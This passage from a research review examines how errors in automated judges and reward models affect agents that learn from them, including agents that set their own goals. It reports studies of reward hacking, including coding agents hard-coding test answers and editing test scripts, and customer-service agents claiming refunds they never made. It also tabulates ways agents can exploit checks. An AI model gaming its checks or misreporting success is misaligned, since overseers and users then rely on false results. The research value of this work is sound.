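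Finally, the rewarded behaviour has to displace the search for the correct one. The agent now has a reliable source of reward, so it explores less, and p falls. A false success can do lasting damage this way, because the wait never ends if p falls to zero, whereas missed successes only multiply the wait by a constant. The agent that kept walking to the locked door is an example.

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which treats the reward model as an estimate h(s) of the future reward V*(s) that an ideal agent could still collect from state s. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of the final reward by 1%. With 100 steps to go, V* is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If a false success makes it look as if only 50 steps remain, h is about 0.61. Earlier work showed that if h never exceeds V*, part of the gap between the learned policy and the best one has a known upper bound.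 A single overestimate can void that guarantee. But the argument compares worst-case limits, not actual learning speeds, and the bound gets looser as h falls further below V*, so the argument doesn't prove that false negatives are harmless.

### When a missed success costs more

If successes are rare enough, an agent may not succeed again after the judge misses a success. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With a perfect judge, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one deserved reward. If the judge misses half of all successes, that chance falls to 39%. A more lenient judge may not solve this, since passing even 1% of failures would produce about ten false rewards. Demonstrations or a novelty reward would help more, by making successes more common.

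A judge can also miss the same kind of success every time, as ELLM's check did with "chop grass". The agent then gets no reward, however long it trains, unless it learns a strange way of reaching the goal that the judge happens to recognise.

Under many training methods for language models, false negatives can discourage correct answers as well as slow learning, especially when success is common. These methods compare several attempts at the same problem and discourage those that score below the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed and the judge misses one of them, the average reward is 1/8, and the missed success falls only slightly below it. If six succeed and the judge misses one, the average is 5/8, and training pushes the model firmly away from a correct answer.

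Some false positives are also useful, as ELLM's were for exploration. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding partly correct attempts can help in this way, and that their very sparse tasks may overstate the harm from false positives.

### Language models that learned from wrong rewards

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models that train on automatically checked mathematics and programming problems. People or existing datasets supply the problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in such checks and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate.

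Random errors mostly slow learning. In the simplest analysis, they multiply the learning signal by 1 − α − β, the same factor by which they shrink an autotelic agent's measured progress. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, which makes the factor 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. With half the rewards reversed, the factor is zero, and Qwen didn't learn. A Llama model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, so tolerance varies a great deal between models.

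False positives lowered scores slightly more than false negatives here too. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), models trained on programming problems with correct rewards scored 20.8. Those trained with a factor of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. False negatives also lowered scores in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing those of an ordinary mathematics checker raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

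Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more damaging. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. But false positives can be harmless if the model never learns to produce them. One set of weak programming tests inflated the training reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on other problems.

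Some models improved even when their rewards carried no information. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised answers. This fits a finding in the survey that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of each test problem, could reproduce the rest for over half of them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards gave reliable gains on newly generated calculations. Memory may not be the whole explanation, since another study in the survey found gains in other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) links the gains to abilities the starting model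 already has, which random rewards may make easier to bring out.

Two differences explain most of the contrast with Montezuma's Revenge. The language models already had much of the skill they were practising, whereas Huang and colleagues' agents had to discover it. Random rewards also don't consistently favour any wrong behaviour, whereas an agent rewarded for falling off a cliff gets that reward every time it jumps. An autotelic agent with a pretrained language model as its policy may therefore tolerate random errors on familiar goals. There is less reason to expect this when the goal is new to the model or the judge repeats its mistakes.

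An agent whose policy and judge come from the same model could also reinforce its own misconceptions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained on answer keys made from its own wrong answers. The model earned a 149% higher average reward than with correct keys, because it easily rediscovered its old mistakes, and it explored less. Gupta and Joshi report a loss of nine points on a mathematics test.

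Training can partly compensate for a checker's errors if the error rates are known, but nobody knows them in advance for a newly invented goal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, correct the learning signal for the checker's false positives and false negatives. According to the survey, one such correction failed on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

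### Do newer judges change the result?

Newer models still make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, giving 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected a lot of reward from a vision-language model but never completed the task.

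However, a strong judge can now help an agent that learns from scratch. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge attempts at 12 simulated manipulation tasks that people had assigned. Its system, VLMeg, trains a video generator on three to five expert videos per task, and the generator produces an example of success for each attempt. VLMeg passes an attempt to the judge only if at least one frame closely resembles the end of that example. The judge then compares the best-matching frame with the example. An additional reward for following the generated video helps the agent reach such frames. In tests on several of the tasks, agents did better with the judge than with this additional reward alone, whereas Huang and colleagues' original judges had added little or nothing to a novelty reward.

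Much of the improvement comes from controlling the judge's input. In a tap-closing task, the judge was right every time when the robot's arm was close to its position in the expert videos. When the arm was far from that position, the judge accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so its verdict carried no information about whether the robot had succeeded. An agent that invents its own goals has no expert videos of them, so VLMeg's solution would be hard to transfer to it.

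In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that false positives still matter. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a recent visual reward model. The robot had already learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17% of attempts. Training with Robometer raised this to 27%, but the share in which it opened the upper drawer instead rose from 14% to 25%. When the simulator gave the rewards, success rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by less than two. The same problem occurred with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and when the Robometer-trained policies ran on a real robot.

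Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Luo and colleagues show that, under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Most failures achieved nothing and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. A threshold like BiMI's would probably not help, because the two outcomes score almost the same. Returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position in the simulator, then scoring new images of the result, did help. Wrong-drawer failures then averaged 0.19, compared with 0.27 for all attempts, and their frequency rose by only about two points.

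These studies overturn the broad form of the 2024 finding, since an agent can now learn more from a good judge with enough support than from exploration alone. They don't overturn the claim that false positives usually harm learning more than false negatives do, because neither VLMeg nor *CriticHack* repeats the simulated comparison of the two errors at a current judge's error rates.

### When the agent has set the goal itself

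People assigned the tasks in all of these experiments, so applying the results to self-set goals is an inference. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent falsely rewarded for reaching the door is still in the room and hasn't earned the game's own reward, so the experimenters can see that it has failed. An agent that invented its own goal often has no second measure of success. After a false success, it treats the goal as mastered, so it practises the goal less and is unlikely to discover the mistake.

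The agent may then build other goals on the one it falsely recorded as achieved. LMA3 splits a new goal into up to four goals it has already recorded, and its judge passed about 9% of failures in a small test. If one record in ten were false, a goal made of four would include at least one false record 34% of the time. The agent would fail at the new goal for a reason its records don't show, or the judge would pass the failed attempt and add another false record.

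The drawer experiment suggests such errors could be hard to notice. If an agent gets better at slicing the yellow potato but also slices the red one more often, its recorded success rises quickly and its learning progress looks healthy. Some of the progress is real, so even an overseer who checks a few attempts may be satisfied.

Missed successes can also do more harm when goals build on each other. If an agent makes steam once by accident and the judge misses it, the agent loses the chance to set itself any goal that starts from steam. But an agent with thousands of possible goals can usually pursue others, whereas an agent with an assigned task can't switch to an easier one. This favours using a strict judge to record which goals the agent has mastered. The agent could practise with a more lenient judge, as long as it doesn't treat those rewards as proof that it has learned the skill.

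## How agents pass a check without reaching the goal

An agent that trains against a fallible checker can learn to seek out the checker's errors, as the robot that opened the upper drawer did. How likely this is depends on the checker's error rate, the number of attempts, and whether the errors follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

### Many attempts against one check

Colas and colleagues found that LMA3's judge passes 9% of failed attempts. If a judge with this rate makes its errors at random, the chance that it accepts at least one of n failures is 1 − 0.91ⁿ, which is 61% for 10 failures and 91% for 25. One such error is enough for LMA3 to record a false success.

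Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for systems that generate many answers to an assigned problem and submit one that a checker accepts. The same calculation applies to an agent that keeps trying to reach a goal until its judge says yes. If a is the chance that an attempt succeeds and the judge accepts it, and s is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt at all, the chance of ending up with a real success within N attempts is

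(a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

If an agent succeeds on 5% of attempts and its judge gets 9% of successes and 9% of failures wrong, the judge accepts 13.1% of attempts (s), and 4.55% of attempts are real successes that it accepts (a). If the agent stops at the first accepted attempt, it has a 97% chance of being accepted within 25 attempts, but only a 34% chance of ending up with a real success. More attempts make acceptance more likely, but they can't raise the chance of ending up with a real success above a/s, or 35%, because that is the share of accepted attempts that are real successes.

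A pass that comes after many failed attempts deserves the most suspicion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined models that kept writing programs for assigned coding problems until one passed the tests. False positives became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt was independent of the previous ones. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so the problems left were mostly hard ones, on which a pass was more likely to be false. For the same reason, late passes would be less reliable in an autotelic agent that returns to its unmastered goals.

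### Why errors repeat, and why that makes them easier to learn

Language-model judges don't make errors at random. When Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on a set of mathematics problems, at least six had accepted a third of the wrong answers. A judge that accepts a wrong answer once also tends to accept it again.

Asking a language-model judge again helps less if it tends to accept the same failures each time. With independent errors, a majority vote of three verdicts would reduce a false-positive rate of 9% to about 2%. But suppose the judge has an 80% chance of accepting each of a tenth of the failures, and a 1% chance of accepting each of the rest. A single verdict and a majority of three would then both wrongly accept about 9% of failures.

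The chance of a false success over many attempts also depends on whether the judge repeats its errors on the same goal. Suppose it accepts every failure at 9% of goals and no failures at the others. For a goal picked at random, the chance of at least one false success in ten failed attempts is then 9%, compared with 61% if the errors were independent. But an agent pursuing one of those 9% of goals is rewarded every time it fails, and can learn from those rewards.

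Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the attempt, such as its format, and random if it depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. An agent can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. For example, suppose an agent slices the yellow potato in 5% of attempts, slices the red one in 8.55% and otherwise achieves nothing, and the judge accepts any sliced potato. Slicing the red potato accounts for 9% of the failures, so the judge's false-positive rate is again 9%.

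In a simple model of training, rewarded behaviours replace unrewarded ones, and equally rewarded behaviours stay in the same ratio. The agent ends up slicing the yellow potato in 37% of attempts and the red one in 63%. It now fails in only one way, and the judge accepts that failure every time. The false-positive rate has risen from 9% to 100%, although the judge hasn't changed. Random errors by the judge couldn't produce this result, because no type of failure would earn more than another.

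In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, researchers trained language models on arithmetic problems using a checker with deliberate errors. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about the 50th training step. Almost every answer then earned the reward, and the models stopped improving.

The damage from a checker's error depended on the behaviour it encouraged. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word but still got most of the arithmetic right. With the "python" checker described earlier, they learned to write code and make up its output, so their accuracy collapsed. The false-positive rate at the start of training did not predict the damage, so the error rate of a judge like LMA3's, which comes from a single sample of attempts, may not predict it either.

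### How coding agents gamed their tests

A programmed checker makes systematic errors whenever the agent reaches a state that the checker's programmer didn't foresee. In one early case, a program that evolved computer code had to sort a list, and the check tested only whether the output was in order. The program returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) recounts this case and measures how often modern coding agents game their tests. The researchers assigned the goals, giving agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a blank solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could read and edit every file. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

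The tests for nine of the problems contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. Gabor and colleagues call these problems ambiguous and report them separately.

| What the agent did | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers to test cases, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified the tests, same problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
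| Used a shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem, same problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers to test cases, nine ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |

Clear cheating was rare on the unambiguous problems, and it often failed. Some of Claude's hard-coded solutions didn't pass the visible tests. Gemini changed the test script, but the solution it then submitted was correct. Shortcuts were more common, such as working out small inputs properly but returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify shortcuts as undesirable but not as reward hacking, since they may be an agent's best effort. If the goal is a general solution, though, a shortcut that passes the tests is a false success. By this standard, about seven of the 70 or so Claude submissions that passed the visible tests on unambiguous problems were false successes. Three of the seven also passed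 the hidden tests.

The nine ambiguous problems are too few to give precise rates, but they suggest that false negatives can encourage cheating. If the tests reject a valid answer, an agent may have no honest way to pass. An autotelic agent would be in a similar position if its checker always rejected real successes at some goal.

These agents used models from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a simpler setup and found no clear trend over time. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but they may now cheat on harder problems that the benchmark doesn't contain.

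When agents set their own goals, their access to the checking code matters most. An agent in Crafter can't edit the game's code, so it can exploit only gaps in the check's logic, but an agent that works on a computer could also rewrite the check if it can change the files that contain it.

#### Judges looking for cheating

Gabor and colleagues asked seven language models whether each of 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code involved cheating. Each model received the problem and the final code but not the tests. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed no known cheating and flagged one honest solution. On the ambiguous problems, it flagged two honest solutions and missed two cases of cheating, though most of these four errors were debatable.

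The record on unambiguous problems is less impressive than it looks, because the rates in the table imply only four cases of cheating by these two agents. The researchers also spot-checked only some of the submissions that no detection method had flagged, and assumed the rest were honest. Still, GPT-5 wrongly flagged only one of the 290 submissions to these problems as cheating.

### Judges that accept a confident ending

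Advani (2026) took a much less favourable view of judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of agents that wrongly report success. The study analysed 9,876 attempts at customer-service tasks from the tau2-bench benchmark. People assigned the tasks, and code compared the final state with the required one. In a false success, the agent might tell the customer that it has processed a refund when the database shows none. At least 36% of the 1,730 failures were false successes.

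Advani tested five judges on a sample of about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Each judge read the attempt and returned a verdict with its confidence, which Advani converted into a score for how likely the attempt was to be a false success. Advani measured accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

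The best result from any judge with any prompt was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o never exceeded 0.545. Sonnet scored 0.632 when it had the full specification of what the agent needed to achieve, so missing information about the task doesn't explain these results.

According to Advani, the judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking whether the agent had made the required changes. Three judges scored failures 0.27 to 0.36 more favourably when the agent ended confidently than when it admitted it couldn't finish. In a small additional test, rewriting an admission of failure in confident language changed the verdict in about 20–25% of cases.

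Confident language can't fully explain the judges' poor performance. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and removing everything the agent wrote gave 0.605. The judges still performed poorly when they were given little besides the customer's requests and the database's replies. Their main weakness seems to be failing to infer from those replies what had changed.

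The attempts contained useful evidence. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs, trained on labelled attempts, scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It had learned how failed attempts tend to read and did not check the database. Its score fell below 0.70 when it moved between airline and retail tasks.

Advani also reports a second experiment, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps, where the best judge scored only 0.537. Every attempt in this sample had failed, and the experiment compared failures that the agent had reported as successes with failures that it had reported as failures. A judge that correctly rejected every attempt with the same confidence would have scored 0.5, so the low scores don't show that judges can't recognise failure, and the tau2-bench result is better evidence.

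#### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Newer judges can't explain the whole difference, because both studies used GPT-4o as a judge. On the unambiguous contest problems, it missed one case of cheating and gave no false positives. On tau2-bench, it did little better than chance.

A judge can see hard-coded answers in the program it reads, but to decide whether a customer got the right refund, it has to follow a sequence of database operations and compare the result with the request. About a third of Claude's submissions to the unambiguous contest problems were honest but wrong. A judge looking for cheating was right not to flag them, but a judge deciding whether an agent met its own goal would have to reject them.

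Differences between the samples also make the contrast look larger. Most of the contest submissions were plainly honest, whereas all of Advani's false successes were failures that the agent had presented as successes. Advani's results are therefore a poor estimate of a judge's accuracy on ordinary attempts, but they better show which failures training against a judge would encourage.

Other evidence suggests that judges struggle with difficult cases. Gabor and colleagues note that another study found judges much worse at detecting cheating in large software projects than in contest problems. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. But on 25 mostly difficult cases with clear human labels, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy either,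 since the shared verdict was wrong in five of 23 labelled cases where the two agreed.

Judging is easier in LMA3 than in Advani's work in one respect, because LMA3's agent can use only fixed commands and so can't write "I have tidied the kitchen" into the log. An autotelic agent that used a chat window or a terminal could write much of the judge's evidence itself.

### When agents check their own work

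Some agents also decide for themselves whether to stop or keep working. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable these decisions are. Ten agents worked on assigned tasks through a computer's command line. The researchers found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated the computer's state at that point and ran the official test, so they could compare the result with the agent's own check.

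The agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases. But the checks detected only 61% of wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that about 30% of first solutions were correct, so passing the check was weak evidence of success. Under these conditions, an autotelic agent that recorded a goal as mastered whenever its own check passed would be wrong about half the time.

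An agent can also underestimate its own progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents on tau2-bench end each message with a tag for the stage they had reached, then compared the tags with the state of the environment. Before acting, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage more than 90% of the time. After they had changed something but before they had finished, they were right at most 12% of the time. For models with this weakness, most of the wrong tags named an earlier stage, and only 10–18% claimed that an unfinished task was complete.

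GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake, often failing to recognise that a task was complete. After the researchers removed a formatting wrapper from its replies, it was right every time while a task was still in progress, but it recognised completion only 48% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the instructions, since a model could reasonably hesitate to call a task "completed" after passing the customer to a human. In an autotelic loop, this mistake would waste steps or discard a success, which is usually less harmful than recording a false success.

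Wang and colleagues advise against relying only on an agent's own reports to decide whether a task should continue. In one example, an agent had to restore a customer's internet speed to at least 200 megabits per second. It declared the task finished when the speed was 27.5, and the system stopped. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* argues that such a stopping rule should count as a reward, because an agent can satisfy it without making progress.

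None of these agents earned a reward for a favourable report, so the figures don't show what training with such a reward would do. *StraTA* (2026) gives some evidence that self-judgement need not get worse under training. Its agent received part of its reward from its own verdicts on individual steps. Over the first 50 training steps, agreement between those verdicts and GPT-5.5's rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. GPT-5.5 then reviewed 400 attempts and confirmed no cases of deception. However, the self-judgement was only an additional reward. Because a language model also did the audit, errors that both models share could have gone unnoticed.

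### What an agent can exploit in each kind of check

The weaknesses of a check depend on what it reads and on how much of that the agent controls.

| Weakness | Where it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A state that the code doesn't cover | Programmed and generated checkers | An empty list passes a test for sorted output |
| A test that the agent can edit | Code stored where the agent can write | The agent changes the expected answers |
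| Persuasive text | Judges that read what the agent writes | The agent claims to have issued a refund |
| The camera angle | Judges that see images or video | A gripper in front of a mug seems to be holding it |
| Vague wording | Judges, and models that translate goals into code | Putting away one knife passes as tidying the kitchen |

The gripper and knife examples are hypothetical. In the knife example, the judge isn't necessarily wrong, because putting the knife away satisfies one reasonable reading of the goal. The agent can still learn to choose the reading that takes the least work, and a more accurate judge wouldn't prevent this.

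Some mistakes can pass more than one kind of check. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the data show 78%. A programmed check that the file exists will pass the report, and a language-model judge may pass it too if it assesses only overall quality. A judge can also approve work because of inputs unrelated to the task, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge's score rose while the agent's work did not improve.

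When an agent writes its own tasks and checks, they may be flawed before its first attempt. *AutoDataBench* (2026) screens tasks written by agents for several faults, including checks that never examine the result and answers that a solver can reach without doing the task. These are ordinary mistakes, but an agent that later practises on a flawed task can earn its reward without learning to do the task.

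### Drifting towards goals that are easy to pass

In the cases so far, the goal is fixed and the agent looks for an attempt that passes. An agent that sets its own goals can also change the goal, which gives it another way to find the judge's errors.

Suppose an agent can generate 1,000 goals, all beyond its ability. The judge accepts every attempt at 90 of them and rejects every attempt at the other 910, so its average false-positive rate is 9%. If a person assigns the agent one of these goals at random, there is a 91% chance that it never receives a false reward. An agent that tries all 1,000 will be falsely rewarded for 90 and will record those 90 as mastered, even though it achieved none of them.

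These false successes can then become part of later goals. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, calls this kind of feedback a "contamination trap". If the false-positive rate stays fixed, false results can enter a system's archive faster than new genuine ones.

Goals can also become trivial, which is a different problem because the judge's "yes" is correct. An agent that only maximized its number of successes could repeatedly choose the goal of picking up a knife. Choosing goals by learning progress prevents this, because a mastered goal offers no more progress. This method protects less well against a goal on which the judge's errors are increasing, as in the potato example at the beginning.

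A preference for intermediate difficulty can actively favour misjudged goals. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use such a rule to train a language model to set tasks for another. With ḡ as the solver's average score on a task, the task-setter's reward for difficulty is

1 − 2 × |ḡ − ½|

A task earns the maximum reward of 1 if the solver's average score is one half, and a reward of 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. If scores are yes-or-no verdicts, a worthwhile goal that the agent reaches 10% of the time earns 0.2 with a perfect judge, while an impossible goal earns 1 if the judge accepts half of the failed attempts.

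#### Has any experiment shown this drift?

The closest experiments come from self-play, in which language models set tasks for themselves or for copies of themselves. People choose the general type of task but not the individual tasks. In *SCOPE*, one copy of a model writes questions and assignments from a document, and a second answers them. A third copy, which doesn't change during training, writes a rubric and scores the answers. It also rejects tasks that are unclear or unrelated to the document. Kwan and colleagues report that without this filter, the first copy began to write generic tasks unrelated to its documents because these earned it more reward.

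Without a limit on length, the judge would have rewarded answers for being long. With that limit and the filter, the system learned real skills. One model's average score on eight sets of open-ended tasks rose from 24.4 to 34.8 after three rounds. A different model did the scoring, so the improvement didn't come only from satisfying the judge used in training.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short programs and then predict what each would print. A filter admitted a program only if it ran and printed the same output on two runs. The model's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter but fell below 1% without it, even when the rewards came from running the programs.

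Without the filter, the model's tasks included programs whose output depended on chance, such as the order in which the computer listed a set of items, so no prediction of the output could be reliably right. In some versions, the reward for an answer depended on how many of the model's other answers agreed with it. The model then learned to give the same answer every time, and ambiguous programs earned more reward than clear ones. This resembles a drift towards easily misjudged goals, though the task-setter was rewarded for tasks that seemed difficult, not for tasks whose answers were misjudged.

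The drift can begin well before it affects accuracy on separate test problems, so an overseer who looks only at those problems can miss it. When Pu and colleagues let through just 5% of the programs that failed the filter, the gap between the agreement reward and the model's accuracy on its training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy stayed stable until the filter was much looser.

A reliable check doesn't always prevent a drift towards useless goals. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model generated mathematical theorems for another to prove, and a program verified every proof. The first model still began to produce degenerate problems if it lacked either a model to judge their quality or a set of unsolved problems to work from. Among the ScienceWorld agents with the exhaustive peer, minor goals similarly crowded out the ones that mattered to the experimenters.

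Experiments have shown that systems which set their own tasks can drift towards useless or ambiguous ones. None has shown an autotelic agent increasingly choosing goals that its language-model judge gets wrong, so that claim still rests on argument. SIMA 2 made real progress practising in ASKA while one model set its tasks and another judged them, which is evidence that such a drift isn't inevitable. But the SIMA Team didn't report whether the share of misjudged tasks changed during practice.

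The single error rate reported for LMA3 can't show whether the agent's goals became easier to misjudge during training. To test this directly, people could label attempts at a sample of goals the agent chose early in training and a sample it chose late. If the judge's false-positive rate were higher on the later sample, the agent might have chosen goals that were easier to misjudge, or it might have learned to exploit the judge. A second test would have to separate these causes. The agent could attempt the same set of goals early and late in training, so that any rise in the false-positive rate on those goals would come from learning to exploit the judge.

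## Testing the check before the agent trains on it: Self-Challenging agents and Reward Engine

A check's errors are hard to measure once training has begun, because the agent's attempts keep changing. Before training, a designer can look for errors by running the check on attempts whose correct verdict is already known. An overseer could do this by hand for one of OMNI-EPIC's generated checks, but a system that writes thousands of goals has to do it automatically.

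### A task that comes with its own tests

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks it had written for itself in environments that people chose. As the challenger, the model tries out an environment's tools and then writes a task. As the executor, it attempts such tasks and learns from the results. In two of the four environments, the agent serves customers of an online shop or an airline. These two come from TauBench, the predecessor of tau2-bench.

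Each task has four parts:

- an instruction in plain language
- a verification function, which is code that checks the final state or the agent's answer
- an example solution, which the verification function must pass
- three failure cases, which it must reject

In a sample task from the challenger's prompt, a customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, using a particular credit card, and to cancel a different order. The verification function looks up both orders in the shop's database. One failure case has the wrong replacement, and another has both the wrong replacement and the wrong card.

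The system resets the database, runs all the code and accepts the task only if every part behaves as required. Otherwise, the challenger receives the error message and can revise the task.

The two sample failure cases don't test whether a check verifies the card. A check that ignored the card would still reject both, because each has the wrong replacement. A better failure case would be one in which only the card is wrong.

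### What the filter removed

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the filter in the online shop. For each version, one of the researchers examined 50 attempts at tasks that had passed.

| What a task needed | Share of tasks that passed | Main fault in the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A verification function that runs | 47.7% | The task or its check was impossible to satisfy |
| An example solution that passes as well | 9.5% | The check was too lenient |
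| Failure cases that the check rejects as well | 5.2% | The instruction left out necessary information |

Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the share of false positives among the tasks that remained. Suppose 3% of the original tasks have a check that passes everything. They would all survive the filter, because any example solution passes, and would make up about a third of the 9.5% of tasks that remain. In some of the actual false positives, an agent could pass by doing nothing.

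With failure cases added, the researcher found no false positives. But as with FIND's judge, the sample was so small that the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Checks written by people can be too lenient in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that 40% of TauBench's airline tasks counted as successes if the agent took no action, and they excluded those tasks. Doing nothing is therefore a useful failure case for almost any goal, and nobody has to write it separately for each one. *SEES* applies the same test when it discards starting states that already pass.

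The filter does not detect missing information in an instruction. One instruction was "Help me return one of my latest orders". The challenger wrote the task around a specific order, and its example solution returns that order, so it passes. The executor isn't told which order to return, and it gets no reward for returning a different recent one. Zhou and colleagues count these cases as false negatives, along with attempts at impossible tasks, so they use the term more broadly than usual.

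A strict filter can also narrow the range of goals. After filtering, Llama-3.1-8B's tasks became more uniform in difficulty, while those of the larger Llama-3.1-70B varied about as much as before. A weak model may write valid checks only for certain kinds of task, and an agent that relied on it would practise only those.

### What the tested checks did for training

Zhou and colleagues trained the executor on 800 of its own tasks and compared it with an earlier method, in which the same model writes the tasks and judges the attempts without a verification function. The table gives success rates on the benchmarks' own tasks and checks.

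| Environment | Before training | Model judges its own attempts | Tested verification functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Online shop | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average nearly doubled, though web browsing accounts for over 60% of the gain. The two methods also differ in more than the check, because the earlier one writes tasks without first exploring the environment.

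Another experiment helps separate the two effects. Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B attempt the tasks and trained the smaller model to copy it, whether or not the attempts succeeded. The verdicts on attempts therefore didn't affect training, and the two methods averaged 32.2% and 30.1%, a gap of 2.1 points, compared with 10.6 when the verdicts determined the rewards. This suggests that reliable rewards explain much of the improvement, although vague and impossible tasks probably also do more harm when there is no stronger model to copy.

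Better tasks would still help. In the calculation environment, the model learned more from 800 tasks that people had helped build and inspect than from 800 of its own.

### Reward Engine: attack, repair, then freeze

Zhou and colleagues discard a task whose check fails. *Reward Engine* tries to repair the check instead. People assigned its tasks, which include office work such as writing a report from a spreadsheet. The system improves the agent's output without changing the model's weights.

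Working only from the task, three language-model judges list what a good result requires, then revise the list after seeing three ordinary attempts. The system then turns each requirement into a check. Some checks are code, such as a function that recalculates a completion rate from the source data. Others ask a language model about specific evidence. Correctness gets a pass or a fail, while quality can also get a partial pass. Each verdict comes with its evidence, such as the expected and observed rates. If the evidence is missing, the check gives no verdict, an option that Voyager's critic lacked.

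Next, the system attacks its own checks with three kinds of case: some that should pass, some that break one requirement, and some near misses. Language models label the cases without seeing the checks or the intended answers. When a check disagrees with a label, the system drafts a repair and accepts it only if the repaired version

- still agrees with every label that the old version matched,
- corrects at least one of the new disagreements, and
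- gives a verdict on every case collected so far.

The first condition prevents a repair from undoing earlier ones. For example, loosening a check to allow for rounding might make it accept a completion rate that it had correctly rejected. But language models assign the labels, and the rule preserves any wrong labels too. It also guarantees nothing about cases that the attack never produced.

After the repairs, the system freezes the checks while the agent works. The agent can revise its output twice in a round, using feedback from up to three checks each time. If the system finds a fault in a check during a round, it waits until the next round to correct it.

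#### Which steps helped

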